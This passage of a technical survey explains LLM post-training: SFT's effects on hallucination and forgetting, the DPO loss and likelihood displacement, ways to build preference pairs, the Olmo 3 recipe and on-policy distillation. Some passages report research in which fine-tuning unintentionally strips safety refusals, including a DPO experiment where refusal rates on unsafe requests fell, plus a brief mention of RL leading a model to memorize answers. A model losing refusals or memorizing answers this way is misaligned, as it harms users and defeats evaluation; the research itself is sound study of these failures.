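The last column covers facts that the base model had always answered correctly. After 50 epochs on unknown facts, the model got almost half of them wrong. Early stopping avoided most of the damage because models learn unknown facts slowly, and by that point they had learned few of them. Across mixtures of known and unknown facts, accuracy closely followed

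$$36.9+7.3\,k-8.3\,u,$$

where $k$ and $u$ are the known and unknown facts the model has learned, as shares of the dataset. With a dataset that is half known and half unknown, a model that has learned only the known half scores about 40.6, and one that has learned everything scores 36.4.

SFT may encourage hallucination because it always requires an answer, which teaches the model to guess, or because new facts overwrite old ones. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman et al., 2026) tested these explanations by teaching models invented facts. When the facts were about made-up places with realistic names, such as "Bergadena", the models began to make mistakes about real places. When the names were random strings of characters, the models forgot almost nothing, even after a million new facts. Guessing should have increased in both cases, so the result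 supports the explanation that new facts overwrite similar old ones.

Kaplan and colleagues also found two ways to reduce this forgetting. In their main experiment, ordinary SFT lowered accuracy on previously known facts by about 15 points from its peak. The first method froze a copy of the student after one epoch on known facts, then penalized the student for departing from the copy's token probabilities. This cut the drop to about 2 points, and the student still learned the new facts. The second method trained only the attention layers, which move information between tokens. That student kept its old facts but learned almost no new ones, so this method suits a developer who only wants to teach a way of answering. LoRA and penalties on parameter changes helped little. On 15,000 Alpaca examples, the drops were smaller but in the same order, at 7.4 points for ordinary SFT, 1.7 with the penalty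 and 0.9 with only the attention layers trained.

Adding a few known facts late in training may take less work, and *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that it also reduces the errors.

A developer can also remove facts the model doesn't know from the data. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, split 3,468 human-written training answers into separate claims. For each factual claim, a stronger model wrote five questions, and the base model answered each twice. If those answers didn't support the claim consistently enough, the stronger model rewrote the training answer without that claim. About 79% of the factual claims survived.

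After training on the rewritten answers, Qwen3-4B wrote biographies in which Wikipedia supported 56.2% of the claims, compared with 36.0% after ordinary SFT. But it declined to write 252 of the 500 biographies, up from 4. Based on the published figures, unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to about 2,000, and supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561. The model had mostly learned to decline when it lacked information about a person, which is useful in some products and annoying in others. Training on the base model's own answers instead did not help, probably because they contained its existing mistakes.

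### Forgetting earlier skills

SFT can also damage skills unrelated to the new data. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on math, science questions and tool use in dozens of SFT and RL runs at different settings, and tested the resulting models on benchmarks outside those areas. When the SFT and RL models did equally well on the new task, the RL models had kept nearly all of their earlier ability, while the SFT models had lost a substantial part of it.

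Their explanation is that RL changes the model's outputs less. They illustrate it with a small network that had learned to recognize digits and clothing and then had to sort digits into even and odd. For a picture of a 4, any even digit counted as correct. RL let the network keep whichever correct answers it already preferred, while SFT forced it to copy an arbitrarily chosen one. How much worse the network became at recognizing clothing depended almost entirely on the KL divergence between its old and new outputs on the digit task ($R^2=0.96$). The relationship was weaker in the language models ($R^2=0.71$).

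The choice of training text seems to matter more than the choice between SFT and RL. When Shenfeld and colleagues gave the network the correct labels closest to its existing outputs, SFT caused less forgetting than RL. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model caused about as little forgetting as RL. On the science task, repeatedly sampling the student's own answers and training on the correct ones worked about as well as full RL. A developer who uses another model's text loses this advantage unless the text is close to what the student would write.

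Later comparisons also found that SFT causes more forgetting than RL, but they don't agree on why. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found this across several tasks and models. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), the same Qwen model learned science questions faster with SFT than with RL, but SFT caused more forgetting and disrupted more of the model's internal circuits, the groups of components that carry out a task together. KL divergence alone did not fully predict the forgetting. Both this study and *RL's Razor* used a 3-billion-parameter model, so the size of the effect in much larger students is uncertain.

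Developers who need the teacher's text can still limit how much the student forgets. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) found severe forgetting after ordinary LoRA training. Mixing in general text similar to the model's pretraining data and adding a weak penalty on KL divergence from the original model cut the forgetting more than sevenfold without slowing learning on the new task. A penalty ten times stronger removed nearly all of the forgetting but made the student slightly worse at the new task. Developers also have to test more than the target skill, because training that improves a student's math can also make it stop refusing harmful requests.

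## Preference training on chosen and rejected answers

SFT trains a student to imitate good answers. Preference training also uses worse ones, so each example has a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derived the usual loss for such pairs, DPO, from the objective of RL with a reward model.

### From a reward to a loss on pairs

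Let $p(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the student gives answer $y$, and $p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ the probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the student from before preference training. The reward $r(x,y)$ is a number that rates the answer. RL with a reward model tries to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}).$$

The first term is the average reward of the student's answers. The second penalizes the student for moving away from the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

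If the student could take on any distribution, the best one would be

$$p^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),$$

where $Z(x)$ is the sum of $p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ over all possible answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{p^*(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

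Putting this back into the goal turns it into $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p^*)$, which is largest when $p=p^*$, so $p^*$ is indeed the best solution.

Nobody can calculate $Z(x)$, but a comparison of two answers doesn't need it. As in reward model training, DPO assumes that a judge prefers $y_w$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Both rewards contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, so it cancels. Replacing $p^*$ with the student $p$ and taking the negative logarithm gives the DPO loss:

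$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p(y_w\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{p(y_l\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

The developer averages this over all pairs. Training needs no new answers from the student.

Each training step raises the chosen answer's log-probability relative to the rejected one's, with more weight on pairs the student ranks badly. The weight starts at half its maximum and shrinks as the gap grows in the chosen answer's favor. Rafailov and colleagues found that the student's text could degenerate without this weighting.

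Several variants change part of the loss. IPO trains toward a fixed gap between the two answers, so the gap doesn't keep growing. SimPO drops the reference model and uses the average log-probability per token, which makes answers of different lengths easier to compare. KTO trains on single answers marked good or bad. Others add the SFT loss on the chosen answer.

### When the chosen answer becomes less likely

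The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so very different changes to the student can produce the same loss. With $\beta=0.1$:

| | Change in chosen log-probability | Change in rejected log-probability | $\beta$ × gap | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Student A | +10 | −10 | 2 | 0.127 |
| Student B | −5 | −25 | 2 | 0.127 |

Student B is now about 148 times less likely to write the chosen answer ($e^5\approx148$), yet its loss has fallen as much as student A's. The probability removed from both answers must go to other answers, and the loss doesn't control which ones.

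In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use "likelihood displacement" to mean a fall in the chosen answers' average log-probability. The fall is harmless if the probability moves to equally good answers. To see where it moves, they trained small models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "Maybe", "No" and "Never" gained.

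This happens because a model represents each word as a vector, and training on a pair shifts the model's output toward the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's. Suppose the vectors have two components, negation and emphasis, with "No" at (1, 0), "Never" at (1, 1) and "Yes" at (−1, −0.5). If "No" is chosen over "Never", the difference is (0, −1), so the negation cancels out and training only makes the model less emphatic. Adding that difference to the output leaves the score of "No" unchanged and raises the score of "Yes" by 0.5.

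Longer answers can have the same problem. Razin and colleagues tried to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse more unsafe requests. They sampled two answers to each request from the model and, when only one was a refusal, marked it as chosen. For over 70% of requests, both answers were refusals, so a reward model picked the chosen one. After DPO, the model's refusal rate on the training requests dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B's dropped from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal rates dropped similarly on test requests. *DPO-Shift* (2025) also found likelihood displacement on test data.

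To find the pairs responsible, Razin and colleagues add up the model's internal vectors over the tokens of each answer. With $S_w$ and $S_l$ as the two sums, their similarity score is

$$\text{CHES}=S_w\cdot S_l-\lVert S_w\rVert^2.$$

A higher score means the model represents the two answers more similarly. On UltraFeedback, training on subsets with higher scores caused larger drops in the chosen answers' probability. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other predicted these drops poorly.

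The refusal experiment used a length-adjusted score and kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores. Training on those pairs increased refusals instead of reducing them. Adding an SFT term to the loss also increased refusals, but by less. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well as keeping 5%, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept, so the filter has to discard roughly 85% of the data or more. For ordinary chat training it may be unnecessary, since DPO usually improves chat models despite the displacement.

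### Ways to build pairs

The most common method is to sample several answers to a prompt, score them with a judge or reward model, and pair a high-scoring answer with a lower-scoring one. Hugging Face's Zephyr (2023), which helped make this popular, used UltraFeedback. The chosen answer was the one GPT-4 scored highest, and the rejected answer was picked at random from the other three. Tülu 3 (2024) used the same basic design with 271,000 prompts, newer models to write the answers, and GPT-4o to score them. The scoring alone cost about $10,000.

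Rafailov and colleagues recommend sampling both answers from the student itself. Training then changes the probabilities of answers the student would give. But the student's own answers can also be too alike, as they were in the refusal experiment.

A developer can also use the teacher's answer as the chosen one and the student's as the rejected one. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, show what this teaches. Let $w(y\mid x)$ and $l(y\mid x)$ be the probabilities of answer $y$ among the chosen and the rejected answers, and suppose the two answers in a pair are drawn independently. The student that minimizes the DPO loss is then

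$$p(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\left(\frac{w(y\mid x)}{l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

If $\beta=1$ and the rejected answers come from the reference model, $l$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ cancel and the student matches the distribution of the chosen answers, which is also the target of SFT. With a smaller $\beta$, the student exaggerates the differences between the chosen and rejected answers. At $\beta=0.1$, if an answer is twice as common among the chosen answers as among the rejected ones, its probability under the reference model is multiplied by $2^{10}$, or 1,024, before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1.

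Another option is to edit an answer and pair the original with the revision, as Zhou and colleagues did to train reward models. They removed pairs that differed too little in score or wording. They did not test the pairs with DPO, where very similar answers could cause likelihood displacement. Developers who train models on written principles also use revised answers.

The cheapest method needs no judge at all. A stronger model writes every chosen answer and a weaker one writes every rejected answer. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, compared this rule with several alternatives on UltraFeedback's 60,000 prompts. For the first three datasets in the table, they sampled five answers from one model and paired the answers that a reward model scored highest and lowest. The scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval:

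| Training pairs | Llama-2-7B student | Llama-3.2-1B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6 | 14.2 |
| Best and worst of the student's own answers | 22.4 | 22.8 |
| Best and worst of Gemma 2's answers | 15.9 | 24.6 |
| Best and worst of Mistral's answers | 15.5 | 19.4 |
| One answer from each model, ranked by the reward model | 14.1 | 20.0 |
| One answer from each model, Gemma 2 always chosen | 13.3 | 10.3 |

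Pairs from a single model worked best overall. The last dataset lowered the Llama 3.2 student's score on AlpacaEval but raised its score on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, from 10.9 to 14.9. Llama 2 clearly did best when trained on its own answers, but Llama 3.2 did just as well with Gemma's, so a developer can sometimes reuse another model's pairs.

### Learning from two weak models

The rule that did so badly in Huang and Goyal's comparison worked very well in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, July 2025). Geng and colleagues argue that a student can improve from pairs in which neither answer is better than what it already writes. In their view, the difference in quality between the two answers, which they call the delta, is what matters.

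They first tested the idea by counting sections with bold headings. Llama-3.2-3B averaged 5.9 per answer before training. SFT on answers with three sections reduced this to 4.4. DPO on pairs that preferred three sections to two raised it to 81.1, with almost every word turned into a heading. Reversing the pairs reduced the number to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of sections barely changed it. The student learned the direction of the difference between chosen and rejected answers, but the jump to 81.1 shows that preference training can push a model far past the chosen answers.

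The main experiment used the SFT version of Tülu 3's 8-billion-parameter model and Tülu 3's prompts. Instead of strong models and GPT-4o scores, Geng and colleagues used pairs of small models and always chose the larger one's answer:

| Preference data | Average over 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (the SFT model) | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |
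| Tülu 3's original preference data | 63.0 |

The 3B Qwen model scored 57.5 on the same benchmarks, about the same as the student before DPO. GPT-4o rated the Qwen model's answers 3.98 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.44 for the chosen answers in Tülu 3's data. Even so, the weak pairs produced an equally good student on average, and writing the chosen answers took about 6% of the original computation. The student trained on the weak pairs scored higher on AlpacaEval (36.1 against 32.8) and lower on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions (78.6 against 80.4).

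The researchers trained the student on answers from all 21 possible pairs of seven Qwen models to separate the effect of the delta (the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers) from the effect of the chosen answers' quality. The student's scores rose with the delta until it reached about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then leveled off. Better chosen answers helped only until they were about as good as the student's own. The student therefore seems to have learned mostly from the gap between the answers.

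Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the argument for a simple classifier. Each model is a direction in a space with many dimensions, and its accuracy depends on its angle to the correct direction. A student that is 80% accurate is 36 degrees off, and teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate are 54 and 72 degrees off. Training the student to prefer the better teacher's labels moves it along the difference between the two teachers' directions. Because the better teacher is closer to the correct direction, that difference always points partly the right way. The student improves if

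$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)>\alpha_0\,e,$$

where $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ are the cosines of the angles for the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher, and $e$ measures how far the difference between the teachers' errors lines up with the student's errors. Here the left side is about 0.096, so $e$ must stay below about 0.12. Random errors rarely line up in a space with many dimensions. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such teacher pairs improve the student, provided that training stops before it learns the teachers' errors.

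Real models' errors aren't random, and because teachers and students often learn from the same data, their errors may be more similar than the proof assumes. The experiments also show that a positive delta isn't always enough. Training the student to prefer the 72B Qwen model's answers to those of the 32B or 14B model made it worse, and the probabilities of both answers fell during training. The researchers suspect that training suppressed good behavior because even the rejected answers were much better than the student's. The student had already been through SFT on answers from people and GPT-4o, so the result shows only that the preference stage can do without strong teachers.

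Pan and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They found that better chosen answers consistently improved the student, even with the gap held constant, while changing the quality of the rejected answers made little difference. The two studies partly agree, since Geng and colleagues also found that widening the gap stopped helping after a point. But Geng and colleagues saw little benefit from improving the chosen answers beyond the student's own level. Rejected answers probably matter most when they would otherwise be almost as good as the chosen ones, as happened with Olmo 3.

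### Olmo 3 from start to finish

The technical report on Olmo 3 (December 2025) documents a complete recipe with all its data. The Olmo 3 team trained two kinds of model at 7 and 32 billion parameters. Olmo 3 Think writes a reasoning trace before its answer, and Olmo 3 Instruct answers directly. Both went through SFT, DPO and RL.

The team trained the Think models with SFT on about 2.3 million examples, the largest share being about 750,000 math examples from OpenThoughts3. Where a reasoning trace from QwQ-32B was incomplete, the team had QwQ-32B write a new one of up to 32,000 tokens. QwQ-32B also wrote up to sixteen solutions for each of many programming problems, and the team kept those that passed tests written by GPT-4.1. DeepSeek-R1 answered the chat and safety prompts. The team filtered out incomplete or repetitive traces and answers that mentioned other AI developers. Training ran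 for two epochs, and the final SFT model is a weighted average of two models trained with different learning rates.

Further SFT then stopped helping. When the team trained a development version of the 7B model on new reasoning traces and answers from Qwen3-32B, the model's average over ten benchmarks fell from 70.3 to 64.5. The team guesses that these answers were weaker than the ones the model had already learned from, although Qwen3-32B itself averaged 83.2 on the same tests.

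The same answers became useful once the team paired them with much worse ones. Qwen3-0.6B, which averaged 35.1, generated the rejected answers, and DPO on these pairs raised the student's average to 72.9. The student also became more likely to solve a hard math problem at least once in 32 attempts, so the training did more than make it more consistent on problems it could already solve. The final dataset had 200,000 pairs.

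The Instruct models started from the Think SFT model, which gave better results than starting from the base model. For their preference data, the team first tried the usual judge method, with newer models writing the answers and GPT-4.1 as the judge. The student did no better than with the older data from Olmo 2, probably because nearly all the answers were now good. The team then made the rejected answers worse in two steps, and finally added pairs from the large and small Qwen models:

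| Preference data for a 7B Instruct model | Average over nine benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 51.9 |
| Olmo 2's data | 55.5 |
| Newer models and judge | 55.4 |
| … with weak models always among the candidates | 56.3 |
| … and the worst answer always rejected | 57.4 |
| Large Qwen model over small one | 57.6 |
| Both kinds of pairs together | 60.4 |

In the RL stage, the model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and training favors those that score above the group's average. The Think models trained on about 105,000 prompts. Programs scored the answers in math, code and instruction following, and a judge scored the chat answers. The team first trained the 32B Think model for 750 steps, then later continued to 2,300 and released the result as Olmo 3.1.

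For the 32B models, the scores after each stage were:

| Test | Think: SFT | DPO | RL | Longer RL | Instruct: SFT | DPO | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (math) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 | 35.4 | 49.6 | 54.7 |
| IFBench (instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 | 79.0 | 81.9 | 80.9 |
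| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| Safety | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

DPO brought most of the improvement in chat, and RL later reversed some or all of it. On IFBench, the Think model improved only through RL, while the Instruct model gained more from DPO than from RL. To test whether RL makes DPO unnecessary, the team ran RL on the 7B Think model straight after SFT, skipping DPO. Average scores on ten benchmarks were 70.1 after SFT alone, 72.7 after SFT and DPO, 71.9 after SFT and RL, and 74.1 after all three. These scores come from single runs, so differences of about one point are uncertain.

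### Failures in preference data

Preference training often makes answers longer, because judges and the rule of choosing the larger model's answer tend to favor length. In a fifth of the judged pairs for Olmo 3 Instruct, the chosen answer was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one. In a fifth of the pairs where the chosen answer came from the larger model, it was at least 564 tokens longer. For chat and multi-turn conversations, the team kept only pairs whose answers differed by at most 100 tokens. With this filter, the students' answers were much shorter and their math scores after DPO were lower, but the 7B model trained on the filtered pairs ended up better after RL. The team's explanation is that concise answers made better use of the 8,000 tokens that RL allowed for each answer.

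More pairs can also make a student worse. Olmo 3's scores on AlpacaEval and a set of logic puzzles stopped improving at around 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while its math scores were still rising. The team therefore treated dataset size as a setting to tune, like the learning rate.

When the chosen and rejected answers come from two different models, the student can learn the difference in their styles. In Huang and Goyal's data, Gemma's answers contained more emojis than Mistral's, and students trained always to prefer Gemma used more emojis too. Their remedy is to choose pairs in which quality makes up a large part of the total difference, as measured by

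$$\text{DCRM}=\frac{\sigma(\Delta r)-0.5}{\Delta e+\Delta p+1}.$$

Here $\Delta r$ is the difference in reward, $\Delta e$ is the number of token edits needed to turn one answer into the other, and $\Delta p$ is the difference in their log-probabilities under the student before training. When $\Delta p$ is small, a pair that differs by 100 tokens scores about four times as high as a pair with the same $\Delta r$ that differs by 400. A dataset's average score correlated at 0.59 with the student's improvement on AlpacaEval.

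Huang and Goyal then selected the highest-scoring pair from all the answers to each prompt, instead of the pair with the largest reward difference. For Mistral's answers, this cut the average number of edits from 526 to 339 for the Llama 3.2 student and reduced the reward difference only from 0.021 to 0.018. The new pairs improved that student in every setting they tried. This does not necessarily conflict with Razin and colleagues' advice to avoid similar answers, because their similarity score is based on the model's internal vectors, and similar wording did not reliably cause displacement in their tests. A developer could apply both filters, though neither study tested the combination.

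Off-policy pairs can contain answers the student would almost never write, and changing the probabilities of those answers may do little for the ones it does write. Even the student's own answers become outdated as training changes it. The size of the problem varies. Switching from Mistral's answers to the student's own raised the AlpacaEval score from 15.5 to 22.4 for the Llama 2 student, but only from 19.4 to 22.8 for the Llama 3.2 student. Olmo 3 made large gains with pairs written entirely by other models. When a developer has to use existing pairs, Rafailov and colleagues recommend SFT on the chosen answers first, which brings the student closer to the text in the pairs. Meta used new answers in each of Llama 3's six training rounds, which keeps the data current but takes more resources.

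Labels can also be wrong. With Qwen's 3B and 1.5B models, always choosing the larger model's answer matched GPT-4o's choice on 80.5% of pairs. When Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel the whole dataset, the student averaged 62.9, no better than the 63.4 from the simple rule. In Huang and Goyal's experiment, which always chose Gemma's answer, the reward model preferred the other answer on about 30% of pairs. Relabeling those pairs almost doubled the Llama 3.2 student's score, from 10.3 to 20.0, but raised the Llama 2 student's score only from 13.3 to 14.1.

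The difference between the two studies may come more from style than from the number of errors. Two Qwen models of different sizes write similarly, so mistaken labels may largely cancel out. Gemma and Mistral write differently from each other, so a rule that always prefers Gemma's answer rewards Gemma's style in every pair, even when its answer is worse.

Some label noise limits how far DPO separates the chosen and rejected answers. If every label is right, the student can always lower the loss by widening the gap between the changes in the two answers' log-probabilities. If a fifth of the labels for the same two answers are reversed, the loss is lowest when $\sigma$ of $\beta$ times the gap equals 0.8. At $\beta=0.1$, that gap is about 13.9, and widening it further raises the loss.

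## Training on text the student writes

SFT trains a student to continue text that its teacher wrote, but when the student is used, it has to continue its own text. On-policy distillation, the main alternative, avoids this mismatch by having the student write the answers while the teacher scores every token.

### How the teacher scores a token

In each training step, the student answers a batch of prompts. The teacher then processes each answer and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token at that point. With $q$ for the teacher's probability and $p$ for the student's, the token $y_t$ receives the credit

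$$A_t=\log q(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

Suppose the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05. The credit is $\log 0.05-\log 0.5=-2.30$, so training makes the token less likely in that position. If the student gives it 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the credit is +1.10 and training makes it more likely. When the two probabilities are equal, the credit is zero.

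The teacher processes the student's answers instead of writing its own. This saves a lot of compute, because a model can process existing text in a single pass but has to generate new text token by token. The student also doesn't need to finish its answers, because each token is scored separately.

Thinking Machines gives an example in which the student was asked a question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The right answer is zero, because the ice cubes melt, but the student treated the question as pure arithmetic. The tokens that began a wrong line of reasoning received the largest penalties. The wrong final answer received no penalty, because it followed predictably from the text before it.

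### Reverse KL

The average credit over all the tokens the student might write next is $-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$. Training therefore minimizes the KL divergence from student to teacher, called the reverse KL, while SFT minimizes the forward KL. The two can favor different students. The table uses the same two students as the earlier SFT example, with a teacher that gives a bad answer 0.1% of the time instead of never, which keeps the reverse KL finite:

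| | Teacher | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First good answer | 0.4995 | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| Second good answer | 0.4995 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| Bad answer | 0.001 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Forward KL | – | 0.22 | 1.61 |
| Reverse KL | – | 0.88 | 0.64 |

Reverse KL favors student B, which almost always gives a good answer but has nearly stopped giving one of the two. It penalizes a student heavily for writing things the teacher wouldn't, and only lightly for leaving out things the teacher would write.

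On-policy distillation can't easily teach something the student never writes, because a token that doesn't appear gets no credit. Thinking Machines therefore recommends running SFT first, which can expand the range of text the student might write. Distillation with reverse KL then selects from that range.

Developers can calculate the divergence between student and teacher from the one token the student wrote, from the few most likely tokens, or from the whole vocabulary. Using one token takes the least memory but gives a noisy estimate. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that this noise often made training unstable, so its developers used the whole vocabulary. They had more than ten teachers, and storing over 100,000 probabilities per position for each one would have taken too much space. They instead saved the vectors from each teacher's last hidden layer and recalculated the probabilities from them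 during training.

Computing the loss on only the teacher's most likely tokens can train the student towards the wrong probabilities. If the loss sums $p\log(p/q)$ over those tokens, where $p$ is the student's probability and $q$ is the teacher's, it is lowest when the student gives each one $1/e$, or about 37%, of the teacher's probability and moves the rest to tokens the loss ignores. *MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) corrects this by adding $q-p$ for each token, which puts the minimum at $p=q$.

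Some developers also use forward KL on text the student wrote. *Micius-Flash* (2026) describes a model trained this way, with the KL computed over the teacher's 32 most likely tokens and one category that combines all other tokens.

### Cost and quality

The best-known evidence on cost comes from Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). Alibaba first trained an 8-billion-parameter student on teachers' answers, then continued from the same checkpoint with either RL or on-policy distillation, using only math and code prompts:

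| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on teachers' answers | 55.0 | 42.8 | 42.0 | 55.6 | – |
| … then RL | 67.6 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| … then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

Distillation gave better scores with a tenth of the GPU hours. But the 1,800 hours appear to leave out the teacher's own training, so they may understate the compute that distillation needs. A company that already has a large model, as Alibaba did, can ignore that extra compute when it makes smaller ones.

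Alibaba also reports that distillation widened the range of problems the student could solve, while RL did not. After distillation, the share of AIME problems solved at least once in 64 attempts rose from 90.0% to 93.3% for 2024 and from 83.3% to 86.7% for 2025. Each test has 30 problems, so each gain is one problem and could be chance.

Thinking Machines tried to reproduce the result by first training Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 examples from OpenThoughts3, which brought it to 60% on AIME 2024. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised it to 70%. They estimate that reaching 70% with more SFT would have taken about two million examples and 9 times as much computation, or 30 times as much if the teacher also had to write the answers. They extrapolated the SFT figure from the earlier part of the curve, so the true savings could be larger or smaller.

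Thinking Machines also ran RL on a base model for 70 steps, then used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy matched the teacher in fewer than 10 steps. On-policy distillation can't replace RL here, because RL produced the teacher. Thinking Machines interprets the result to mean that RL uses most of its compute searching for a good strategy, while distillation only has to copy the strategy RL found.

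In another test, the student trained on a single math problem, writing 5,120 answers to it, and still came close to its teacher's AIME score. RL on one problem often leads a model to memorize the final answer. A developer with few prompts may therefore get more from them with on-policy distillation than with RL.

### When the method fails

*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo et al., April 2026) showed that a stronger teacher can fail completely where a slightly weaker one succeeds. The student was the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. One teacher was the 7-billion-parameter model from the same series, and the other was JustRL-1.5B, which is the student itself after additional RL. The 7B model scored slightly higher in math than JustRL, but the student learned nothing from it. With JustRL as teacher, the student closed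 more than 80% of the gap.

Li and colleagues then reversed the roles and made JustRL the student. JustRL lost everything it had gained from RL when its own earlier version was the teacher. It fell to about the same level with the 7B model as teacher, even though that model scored higher than JustRL. Both teachers had learned from R1's answers, and training with either one moved the student back toward the same way of reasoning.

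From these and other experiments, the researchers conclude that on-policy distillation works under two conditions. The teacher must have learned something the student has not, such as new skills from RL, and the two must reason in similar ways. To test the second condition, they trained a 1.7B base model with each of two 4B teachers that had broadly similar scores. One was a base model trained with RL, and the other was Qwen's own chat model. The student learned more from the RL-trained base model, whose likely next tokens matched the student's more often at the start of training.

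In the successful runs, the share of the 16 most likely tokens that student and teacher had in common rose from about 72% to over 91%, but it hardly changed in the failed runs. The failing 7B teacher could tell good answers from bad about as well as JustRL, so this does not explain the failures. If one right and one wrong answer are picked at random, the right one had the higher average credit 75% of the time with the 7B teacher and 73% with JustRL. The researchers suspect that the 7B model's credits push the student in conflicting directions and partly cancel out, but they did not test this.

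SFT can bring the two models closer together. When the 1.7B student first trained on 200,000 of the chat model's answers, on-policy distillation from that teacher worked much better and was more stable. The comparison student got no extra training in place of the SFT, so some of the improvement may come from the additional data.

Long answers are another weakness, because a teacher gives poor guidance on text unlike anything it would write. Li and colleagues got the best results with answers limited to 3,000 or 7,000 tokens. With limits of 10,000 and 15,000, training became unstable, starting at the ends of the answers and spreading toward the beginning. They also had the teacher take over from the student partway through long answers. After 1,000 tokens of the student's text, the teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's, but after 16,000 it was only 2 points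 higher.

In *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) also saw students improve quickly and then stall or get worse, especially when the teacher came from another model family. Sampling eight answers per prompt instead of one didn't help, so noise was probably not the main problem. They instead run RL and use the teacher only to decide which tokens of a successful answer get the most credit. Unsuccessful answers get the ordinary RL penalty. On a set of math tests, this raised a Qwen3-4B student's average from 46.3 to 59.0, compared with 56.0 for on-policy distillation.

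These failures all involve small students, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The largest labs have used the method successfully on long agent tasks. They also tend to meet both of Li and colleagues' conditions, because their teachers are usually copies of the student given additional RL.

### What the method requires

On-policy distillation requires the teacher's probability for every token the student writes, which usually rules out proprietary models as teachers. The teacher must also run throughout training, whereas for SFT it only has to generate the dataset once.

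In the usual form, the student and teacher must share a tokenizer. If the student writes "unbelievable" as a single token and the teacher's tokenizer splits it into "un", "believ" and "able", the teacher has no probability for the student's token. *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (2026) is one attempt to lift this restriction.

### Merging specialist teachers

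When labs use on-policy distillation to merge specialists, the specialists are usually the same size as the student, according to Hugging Face. Each starts from the same base model and gets more RL in one domain.

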